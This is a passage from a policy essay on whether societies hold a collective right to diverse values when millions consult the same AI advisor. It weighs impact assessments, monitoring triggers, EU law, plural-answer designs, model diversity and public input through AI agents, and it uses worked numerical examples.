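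The first right would protect children and people who never use the advisor. It would not guarantee any particular spread of values, because people could still change their minds for other reasons. Suppose surveys show that the advisor has reduced the spread on family duty from 2 to 1.6. The company has tested a version that takes account of each user's values, and that version reduces the spread only to 1.8. If it serves users equally well and costs little more, the company would breach the right by keeping the old version. A company that had no such alternative, or could not have known about the effect, would not breach the right.

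The second right concerns control and could be violated even if values stayed as varied as before. It resembles Marmor's right to a share of political power. A company that sets the default answer for a million people already influences their common life. Users should share in that influence, and so should non-users, because they also live with the results. The right would cover the defaults, such as whether the advisor recommends one course of action or describes several. It would not let the public decide what an individual user may ask or what answer she gets.

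Having a say would not guarantee variety. If people voted on a single default answer about family duty, the few with the strictest views would almost certainly lose. The public might knowingly choose an advisor that gave everyone the same moderate answer. That choice would respect the second right, but the company might still breach the first by carrying it out. The first right therefore needs a rule about when the public may waive it, and children's interest in variety is a reason to make any waiver temporary.

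The third right is closest to existing minority rights. As Marmor suggests, it would entitle a community to certain conditions, but not to its members' continued belief. For example, a congregation might be entitled to adapt an advisor to its teachings on the same terms as anyone else, or to have a general advisor describe those teachings accurately. Raz adds that outsiders' interest in a group's culture can strengthen the group's right. A neighbour, for instance, might want her children to know a family that keeps the Sabbath.

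In the running case as it stands, the company has probably not breached the third right. Many people moved away from the strictest view of family duty, but they were free to keep it, and nobody denied them the means to practise it. Whether the company breached the first right depends on what it knew and what alternatives it had. The clearest complaint is under the second right, since nothing in the case suggests that the million people had any say in how the advisor would answer them.

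### Whether a society can hold a right

In *Taking Group Rights Carefully*, Waldron (2002) treats the logical possibility of group rights as settled and asks what would happen if we recognized them.

One practical difficulty is that a society, unlike a company or a club, can decide things only through its institutions. On the choice theory, a society could not hold the first right at all.

On the interest theory, someone can hold a right without being able to act. A baby has a right to food although she can't demand it, and the pedestrians could have a right to walkways before anyone organized them. But somebody must be able to complain about a breach or agree to a waiver, and that role can go to the wrong people. In the Endorois case, according to the complaint, the authorities refused to register the community's own committee and then picked individuals to consent on its behalf. A company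 could similarly get a few friendly users to agree and present that as society's consent.

The boundaries of the group are also uncertain. People in many countries consult the same advisor, and a default that preserves variety in one country may reduce it in another. Communities overlap, and a law that gives rights to "the devout" has to define who belongs. Some critics of group rights argue that such a law creates the group it is supposed to protect. The second right is least affected by these difficulties, because countries already have ways to decide who may take part in public decisions.

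### Power over dissenters

Group rights can strengthen a community's leaders against its weaker members, and the third right carries the greatest risk of this. Suppose a daughter in a strict family wants to take the job abroad, and everyone she knows tells her it would be shameful. The shared advisor may be the only place she can ask privately about other possibilities. If her community could block the advisor, it would keep its way of life partly by keeping her from learning about other ways to live.

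Kymlicka's *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* describes a dispute about what people need to be able to leave a group. Raz requires an effective right of exit, which includes knowing what the wider society offers and having the skills to succeed in it. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks a formal legal right to leave is enough. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought even Raz required too little, because sexist customs can make it nearly impossible for women to leave. On Raz's view or Okin's, the third right should never let a community cut its members off from a general advisor.

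The joint view gives members some protection against their group because, as Preda points out, a group that is nothing separate from its members cannot have rights against them. Marmor allows groups to use their own resources to encourage a tradition. A congregation could therefore pay for its own advisor and offer it to members for free, but it could not punish a member for using a different one. A monastery might ask more of people who joined as adults and can easily leave.

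External protections may still affect people inside the group. Kymlicka argues that a group can protect itself from outsiders without threatening its members' autonomy, but Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, thinks the problems with cultural rights are much more fundamental. Knight, in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, argues that strong cultural protections can sometimes undermine freedom and equality. For example, if a community received public money for its own advisor, its leaders would probably decide what that advisor said about women who leave.

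The first right poses a different danger to people with unusual values. If everyone has a right to variety, the majority may start to treat a devout minority as a resource it is entitled to keep. The woman who is miserable at her father's bedside must be free to leave, even if she is the last person in her town who lives by that duty. The right should therefore impose duties on companies and the state, but not on the people whose values supply the variety.

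### Protection that freezes values

A right to variety could also preserve views that people have good reason to give up. Marmor raises this problem for universities, where he sees no reason why scholars should be entitled to preserve whatever values they hold at the moment, even if they may expect new colleagues to share some academic values. Similarly, he thinks nobody has a right to Yiddish culture itself, which he considers practically extinct because no distinct minority still practises it.

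This objection applies most strongly to the first right. If the test for a breach compared the present with last year, every successful moral argument would look like damage, so the test should compare people who used the advisor with similar people who did not. If both groups abandon the belief that fathers should choose their daughters' husbands, the company has not breached anyone's right.

The case is harder if only the users abandon that belief. The advisor has then reduced variety, but women are better off. The right would need an exception for views that deny other people their rights, much as the UNESCO Convention bars anyone from invoking cultural diversity to infringe human rights. Such an exception covers forced marriage, but it doesn't settle how to treat views that are merely mistaken or unkind. Somebody would have to decide which of those deserve protection, and people would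 disagree about that too.

The second right freezes much less, since people can change the advisor's defaults when their own views change. Under the third right, a community's members must be free to reform their tradition as well as leave it. A company that let only the elders adapt an advisor would help them settle an argument that the members should have among themselves.

### Whether a regulator's duty would be enough

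A council can have a duty to light the streets without anyone claiming a collective right to street lamps. Similarly, a law could require companies to measure how their AI advisors affect the range of values and to correct large effects, and a regulator could enforce it. This would avoid most of the puzzles about who holds a collective right and who may waive it.

With a right, the company and the state would also owe the protection to somebody. The public could then object if the regulator stopped enforcing the protection for convenience, and a court could not treat the loss as just one consideration among many. But a law can provide some of this without creating a right. The AI Act already lets people report suspected infringements that did not harm them, and lawmakers could let organizations challenge a regulator that did nothing. For the first right, a well-designed duty would probably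 achieve nearly as much with less risk to free expression. Another reason to begin with a duty is that the evidence that advisors narrow values is weak, and lawmakers can revise a duty more easily than a right.

The same reply does not work for the second right. Even if a regulator chose excellent defaults for everyone, the public would still have no say in choosing them. The African Commission made a related point when it held that food aid for the Endorois was not enough and that their choices also had to improve.

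For the third right, the answer depends on whether the community can trust the state. Governments were responsible for many of the settlement policies that Kymlicka describes, and the Kenyan government evicted the Endorois. A regulator might look after a small religious community for years and then decide that a single national advisor would be cheaper. A right would give the community grounds to object that don't depend on the regulator's goodwill.

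## Rules and institutions that could give the right effect

Protecting a plural society, whether as a collective right or as a regulator's duty, requires someone to find out how an AI advisor is changing people's values and someone with the power to make the company respond. Lawmakers could borrow most of the tools for this from environmental, data and media law. Some of these tools only produce information. Those that change the advice itself raise harder questions about free expression and about what users would lose.

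### Mechanisms from environmental law

Pollution often comes from many acts that each do little damage, and it affects people who can't prove a loss of their own. Smuha therefore drew on European environmental law to propose three ways to deal with AI's effects on society.

The first is an impact assessment. Anyone planning a motorway has to assess its effects on the environment before the authorities decide, and the public can comment. In the running case, the company would publish an estimate of how its advisor's usual answers would affect the range of views on family duty, marriage and religion. Congregations and carers' groups could then point out what it had missed. The assessment would be required because a launch is planned, so nobody would have to show that values had already narrowed. But it wouldn't prevent a company from launching, even if the company predicted that the range of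 views would shrink a lot.

The second is public monitoring. The European Environment Agency gives governments and citizens independent information about the environment, and a similar agency could track AI's effects over many years. Smuha concedes that these effects are harder to measure than an oil spill, but notes that researchers already score the rule of law by breaking it into parts. For values, an agency could measure the spread of views on each question, the number of people with rare views and how often people meet someone who disagrees with them. It should publish each result separately, because an average would show no change if the spread fell by 20% on family duty and rose by 20% on diet.

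The third is a set of rights for every member of the public. Under environmental law, people can request information from public authorities without giving a reason, comment on decisions, and go to court if an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law. They don't have to show that they suffered harm. Similar rights would let the neighbours of the million users challenge a missing or dishonest assessment. A judge could order a proper one without deciding how much variety a society needs. But because the judge wouldn't decide that question, a company that had honestly predicted the narrowing would win.

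Smuha proposed these rights mainly for AI that public authorities use. She suggested exploring whether to extend them to private services that have become part of the public sphere, such as social media platforms, while respecting business secrets. An AI advisor with a million users would be a reasonable candidate for this extension. She also cautioned that many harms to society are not specific to AI. An agency that surveyed values in general would also detect the effects of television and migration, and would be less likely to blame chatbots for them.

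### A trigger for the million users

Monitoring achieves little unless lawmakers decide in advance what will happen if the results are bad. Suppose a parliament sets the following levels for any question about how to live.

| Fall in spread among users, compared with similar non-users | What follows |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | The agency publishes the result and repeats the survey a year later |
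| 5% to 10% | The company tests other ways of answering and publishes the results |
| More than 10%, confirmed by a second survey | The company adopts the tested alternative that narrows values least, provided it serves users about as well |

The agency takes the measurements, and a levy on AI companies pays for them. Before the advisor opens to everyone, 20,000 people volunteer for a trial. A lottery gives half of them access immediately, while the rest wait three months. Everyone rates family duty from 0 to 10 at the start and end. The spread of ratings is 2 among the people who waited and 1.6 among the users, which is 20% lower. In groups of this size, chance rarely changes that percentage by more than 2 points. A second trial with new volunteers gives the same result.

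Smaller trials would cause false alarms. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce an apparent fall of at least 5% about once in 18 surveys. An agency that asked 20 questions would therefore expect about one false alarm each time. With 10,000 people in each group, false alarms would almost never happen.

The company then tests two alternatives. The first gives everyone the same answer as before but urges users to talk to two people they trust before deciding. Users give the advice a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.2, and the spread falls to 1.7. The second asks the user what she thinks she owes her mother and reasons partly from that, so its answer lies halfway between the average view and her own. The spread falls only to 1.8, a drop of 10%, and the company has to adopt this version.

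Users might get slightly worse advice as a result. Suppose each user's gain drops from 10 units to 9. If the loss to society is proportional to the fall in spread, it drops from 20 units per person to 10. Each person then ends up 1 unit worse off than without the advisor, instead of 10 units worse off. In this example, the redesign is worthwhile whenever the original narrowing harms each person by more than 2 units. Nobody knows the real figure, and each user would still prefer to use the old version.

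A user may also resent a regulator deciding how she gets advice. The company could address this objection by letting people switch back to the old style of answer. But if a random half of users did so, the spread would fall to 1.70, and the drop would again exceed 10%. Lawmakers would have to choose between a firm limit and a default that people can change. The default is easier to justify to adults who know what they want.

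A more serious objection concerns free expression. In 2025, the Council of Europe consulted the public on draft guidance about generative AI. Responding for an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, Garay and González Mama (2025) argued in *CELE submission to the Committee of Ministers’ public consultation* that any state restriction on expression, even an indirect one through AI, must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

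A numerical trigger is fairly clear because a company can tell when it applies, whereas a general duty to "protect pluralism" would be vague. Necessity is harder to show. Garay and González Mama point out that people still learn from newspapers, libraries, podcasts and one another, and criticize policies that presume long-term effects nobody has demonstrated. The trigger partly meets this objection, because the company does not have to change its advice until two trials have shown an effect.

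They also warn that a state setting standards for AI could promote ideological conformity "under the guise of neutrality". The agency that chooses the survey questions would decide which kinds of variety count, so a government hostile to a religious minority could leave religion out. To make this harder, lawmakers could fix the questions for ten years, take them from long-running international surveys and require the agency to publish its data. They could also forbid the agency to tell a company which view to favour, and make each order expire after two years unless a court renews it. A determined government could still control the survey, but journalists and opposition parties would notice more easily.

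### Who may speak for the people affected

The neighbours of the million users are like residents of a quiet street that navigation apps have turned into a shortcut. The drivers chose to use the apps, but the noise and fumes affect the residents, about whom the apps may hold no data. Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, uses this example to argue that communities need rights over AI systems that affect them. She and a law firm examined three hypothetical cases under British law, concerning police patrols, train fares and social media moderation.

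Content moderation is the closest parallel to a loss of pluralism. If a platform wrongly removes posts in a minority language, the writers can appeal, but readers who would have valued the posts never find out about them.

Tennison considers rights that would apply before and after a company deploys a system. The most demanding is a right for communities to refuse consent, which she rates as having low feasibility. It would avoid giving each person a separate veto, but somebody would have to speak for the community. A congregation's leaders could do this, but people who share only the belief that a parent comes first have no leaders. Lawmakers might also copy the exceptions in data-protection law, which permits some uses without consent if an organization has a legitimate interest or performs a public task. Such exceptions would cover all three of Tennison's cases and probably a popular advisor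 too.

She thinks it is more feasible to make organizations consider information that a community collects about itself. This would help people who barely appear in general surveys. In a group of 10,000, only about 230 people would start above 9 on the scale of family duty, which is too few to study the different traditions among them. A network of strict congregations could survey thousands of its own members and submit the results.

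She thinks the most feasible right is to be consulted during an impact assessment, since many organizations already regard this as good practice. The right should cover everyone the system affects, not only the people whose data it uses. Non-users could then comment on the advisor before launch, although the company would still decide.

For complaints after launch, Tennison points to two British models. In competition cases, one person can sue on behalf of everyone affected who doesn't opt out, and outside funders often pay because the damages can be very large. Like other class actions, this would not help the neighbours. The other model is the *super-complaint* under the Online Safety Act, which lets eligible organizations complain to the regulator Ofcom on behalf of everyone affected.

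A super-complaint fits the running case better because it does not depend on any one person's claim and can lead to a change to the system instead of compensation. A federation of carers' groups could submit one if the agency found a 20% fall and did nothing. Lawmakers would have to extend the procedure to advice and decide which organizations qualify. They would also have to avoid short deadlines, because a change in values might not show up for years. People who challenge a public body in a British court usually have three months, and Tennison estimates that they need at least £20,000 to £30,000.

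Tennison discusses the legal scholar Asaf Lubin's fear that collective data rights would create "unjust collectives", in which a majority's interests override a minority's. Tennison replies that AI already tends to work best for the majority, and that people want these rights in order to protect minorities. Protecting minorities is a good reason to have these rights, but a minority's leaders could still misuse them against their own members. Super-complaints carry less of this risk, because rival organizations can each bring one and none gains power over individuals.

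### What EU law already requires

Parts of such a system exist in European law. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, media pluralism, civic discourse and people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them. The European Commission designates the services covered, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

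Neither article requires the effects to be sudden or the content to be illegal, so a gradual narrowing of political opinion could count as a risk to civic discourse. It is much less clear that a narrowing of views on family duty would be covered, because media pluralism concerns the variety of news sources, and a user who comes to see her duty to her mother differently may have lost no well-being.

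Chatbots also don't fit the Act well. It defines a platform as a service that distributes users' content to the public, and a private conversation does not do this. A chatbot's web search can count as a search engine, but a conversation about a job abroad may involve no search. The most useful provision for the running case may be Article 40, which lets approved researchers request data from designated services to study systemic risks. If it covered an advisor, researchers could find out how similar its answers are.

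In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social media company X, over advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading account badges. The duties in those areas are fairly definite. To punish a company for failing to reduce a diffuse effect on society, the Commission would have to show what the effect was and which measures would have been reasonable.

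The AI Act has separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that popular chatbots run on. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines to include foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". That wording is broad enough to cover a loss of pluralism. But to count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model could narrow values just as much if everyone consulted it.

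A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which an honest advisor does not attempt. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have considerable freedom to decide which ones to include. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so by the end of that year it had had little time to establish how strictly it would interpret these duties.

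The Commission could narrow the gap with guidance that lists the loss of pluralism as a risk and explains how to measure it. This would be quicker than passing a new law, but it would leave a contested decision about free expression to officials, who have less authority to make it than an elected parliament.

### Several answers instead of one

Other proposals would build variety into the advice without waiting for a survey. Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) describes legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry's principle of *multiplicity*, which holds that AI systems should show users that a question has several possible answers, or at least alert them to it. When she asked ChatGPT for important people of the nineteenth century, it tended to name plausible figures, such as Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria, but they were mostly from the English-speaking world.

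Shur-Ofry suggests showing users a notice that other answers exist, or giving them an easy way to raise a model's *temperature*, a setting that makes its output more varied. She also wants people to have a choice of AI systems, so they can get a second opinion, and to learn enough about AI to question its answers.

Raising the temperature would work better for questions about history than for questions about family duty. Someone who asks again about the nineteenth century may learn of a person she had never heard of. But the earlier calculation showed that random variety in moral advice does little to preserve the spread of values. A worried daughter is also unlikely to look for the setting. A notice requires less of her, but it helps only if she then relies less on the advice or asks about alternatives.

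*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger change, replacing the single assistant with several characters, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. The user would see them side by side and have to weigh their views herself. The idea comes partly from multiplayer games, in which each role sees only part of the situation. The researchers note that role-playing games usually give a player three to five active characters, since people can follow only so many voices.

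How this affects the spread depends on what users do with the voices. Suppose the spread starts at 2, the advisor presents three views of family duty, at 2, 5 and 8, and users give a total weight of 0.2 to what they read.

| How users respond | New spread |
|---|---|
| They move towards the view closest to their own | 1.97 |
| They move towards one of the three at random | 1.67 |
| They move towards the average of the three | 1.60 |

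If people hear three views and settle on the one closest to their own, almost all the variety in their values survives, and each person has at least seen two other views. If they instead conclude that the truth must lie somewhere in the middle, hearing three views narrows their values as much as hearing one.

Nobody knows which response is most common. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested plural systems with automated measures or expert ratings, and seldom with long-term users. They cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, with the strongest effects on younger and less educated people. If the characters share an assumption, such as that duty and career always need balancing, users may trust it more because they hear it four times.

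Someone also has to choose the characters. Users may pick ones they find comfortable, while a company's or a government's list will reflect its own idea of diversity. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a set of voices that looks varied in one culture may leave out voices that are important in another. A law that required a choice of perspectives on contested questions would interfere with expression much less than one that specified the perspectives.

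Such a law should also exempt questions that have a correct answer. A daughter who asks how much of a medicine is safe for her mother needs the right dose, and a debate about it could be dangerous. Even on moral questions, someone exhausted after a night at the hospital may want one clear suggestion. The advisor could give that suggestion and keep the other views a click away, though fewer people would then read them.

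### Several advisors instead of one

Developers could also make the advisors more different from one another. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) provides the best evidence that this has lasting benefits. The researchers divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models and trained each model on its share. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers mixed, divided again and used for the next round of training. They repeated this ten times.

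After each round, Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. The single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it got worse quickly. It had the best overall record for only three rounds in one family of models and two in another. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best. With larger models and more text, the best group size rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text reduced the advantage of diversity but did not remove it.

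These results concern the accuracy of small models, and the experiment had no human users. They support the idea that a variety of models can correct one another's errors, but not that this variety keeps people's values diverse. The group of 16 also began with the worst predictions, so a policy that split up data and computing power might give people worse advice for years before any benefit appeared.

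Hodel and West propose three stages of policy. Developers would first publish more about their models' aims and training. Regulators would then monitor how similar the models are, as an early warning. Finally, governments would subsidize distinctive systems or limit the dominance of a few. The second stage would work well alongside the trigger. An agency could ask every popular advisor the same few hundred questions each month, at little cost and without recruiting anyone. If the answers grew more alike, the agency could survey people's values sooner. Similar answers alone would not justify an order, since users might ignore the advice.

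German media law presumes that a broadcaster has too much power over opinion once its channels reach 30% of the yearly audience, and the broadcaster may then have to give airtime to independent producers. A similar rule could require a dominant AI advisor to pass some questions to independent ones.

Limiting ownership would, on its own, barely increase the spread. If a random 30% of users received an answer of 8 from an independent advisor and the rest still received 5, the spread would be 1.62 instead of 1.60. If the independent advisor also answered 5, the spread would stay at 1.60. Ownership limits restrict a company's power, which is valuable for other reasons, but they do not ensure that firms give different advice or that the advice reaches the people it suits.

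Support for particular communities does more. Suppose everyone who starts above 8, about 7% of the population, consults an advisor rooted in their own traditions whose answer is 9, while everyone else still hears 5. The overall spread then falls only to 1.71, and the number of people above 9 stays at 22,800 per million instead of dropping to 6,200. A small public grant could therefore protect a rare way of life much better than it protects variety in general, though it would not reach people without a settled view.

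Public funding gives the state influence over AI, but the state can provide it without deciding what AI advisors say. Garay and González Mama recommend *digital public goods*, which include open software, open data and open AI systems that anyone can use. A congregation, a university or a group of humanists could each build its own advisor using the same public systems. They also caution against expanding copyright to restrict AI training, because only established companies might then be able to afford to build models. Avoiding that expansion could help preserve variety, but it could also deny writers payment they may reasonably want for their work.

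### Less accurate advice, or less of it

The most drastic proposal comes from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of knowledge collapse. In the model, agentic AI gives people advice for their own situation, and when that advice is very accurate, it discourages them from learning and so erodes general knowledge. According to MIT's summary of the paper, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI would let general knowledge recover beyond its tipping point. The government would then permanently cap the AI's accuracy at the level that is best for society in the long run.

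To apply this, a government would have to know where the tipping point lies, and nobody has measured it. A cap also makes sense only if the damage grows faster than the benefit. Let k be how heavily people rely on an advisor, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). In the earlier example, full reliance gave each person a gain of 10 and a loss of 20. If both are proportional to reliance, each person ends up with 10k − 20k, which is negative whenever k is above 0, so the best policy would be no advisor. If the loss grows with the square of reliance, each person ends up with 10k − 20k². People are then best off at a quarter of full reliance, where each has a net gain of 1.25.

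"Accuracy" also has no clear meaning for advice about what a son owes his father. A regulator could make the advisor worse at predicting care costs, and people might trust it less on everything. That would reduce the narrowing of values, but people would also make more mistakes about care costs, and those mistakes do nothing to preserve different values.

A moratorium might not restore lost variety quickly, and a congregation that closed before variety recovered might never reopen. In an earlier example, people consulted the advisor repeatedly, ordinary life added variation with a standard deviation of 0.6 between conversations, and the spread settled at 1. If those conversations were a year apart and then stopped, ordinary life would take more than eight years to raise the spread back to 2.

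The objection about worse advice is strongest here. The woman who gained 30 units because she had nobody else to ask would lose the most, while richer people could pay a counsellor. Withholding good advice from her to preserve pluralism for other people treats her as a means to their benefit. People could also get around the rule by using a foreign chatbot or running a model on their own computer.

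The same research supports a gentler policy of pooling what people learn, for example through public forums, professional networks and open collections. A library or broadcaster could do this for values by collecting accounts from people who stayed with a parent, people who left and people who regretted either choice. These accounts would replace some of the examples lost when people take their dilemmas to a chatbot, without requiring anyone to accept worse advice. Their effect on the diversity of values would depend on how many people read or listened to them.

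### Letting the public set the defaults

Someone has to decide which questions the agency asks, how much of a fall in spread is too much, and how the advisor answers by default. If people have a right to share in those decisions, neither a company nor an agency can make them alone. But ordinary consultations reach few people, and the subject is technical.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could help. An agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents, while another agent drafts the policy. In the main experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities by being represented by an agent, joining a discussion themselves, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

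Most participants preferred to take part themselves. They rated the agents below direct discussion and above the single system. The agents' satisfaction rating was 68% of the way from the single system's rating to direct discussion's, and their fairness rating was 82% of the way.

In the direct discussion, though, each person talked with four AI agents and no other humans, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can approximate an assembly of citizens. Participants also changed their views, more so when they took part directly, so a consultation about an advisor's influence could itself change what people value.

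Anthis and colleagues ran almost 6,000 further discussions using simulated people to find out which agents had the most influence. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Of the five underlying models, Claude had the most influence and Mistral the least. If citizens could choose and instruct their own agents, those who knew these tricks would have more power. A fair process would give everyone the same model, limit message length and vary the speaking order.

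An earlier test by the same researchers shows that the wording of the task also matters. When agents had to write a general statement on governing groups of AI agents, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Most people would probably also agree that an advisor should "respect different values", so a better task would be to divide 100 points among four aims, such as giving clear recommendations, starting from the user's own beliefs, presenting opposing views and encouraging her to talk to family.

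Giving the public a say would not guarantee variety. Even defaults that divided answers in proportion to public opinion would do little to preserve variety unless the advisor also matched the answers to users. Members of the public who take part should therefore see trial results, including how each option affects people with rare views.

Assemblies should also include some of the people who hold the strictest view of family duty. If they make up 2.3% of the population, an assembly of 100 people chosen by lot has a one in ten chance of including none of them. An assembly of 1,000 would have about 23. Agents arguing on people's behalf could make assemblies this large affordable, but Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions shifted towards their model's own bias during a debate. Each person should therefore be able to read what her agent argued and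 correct it before the assembly votes.
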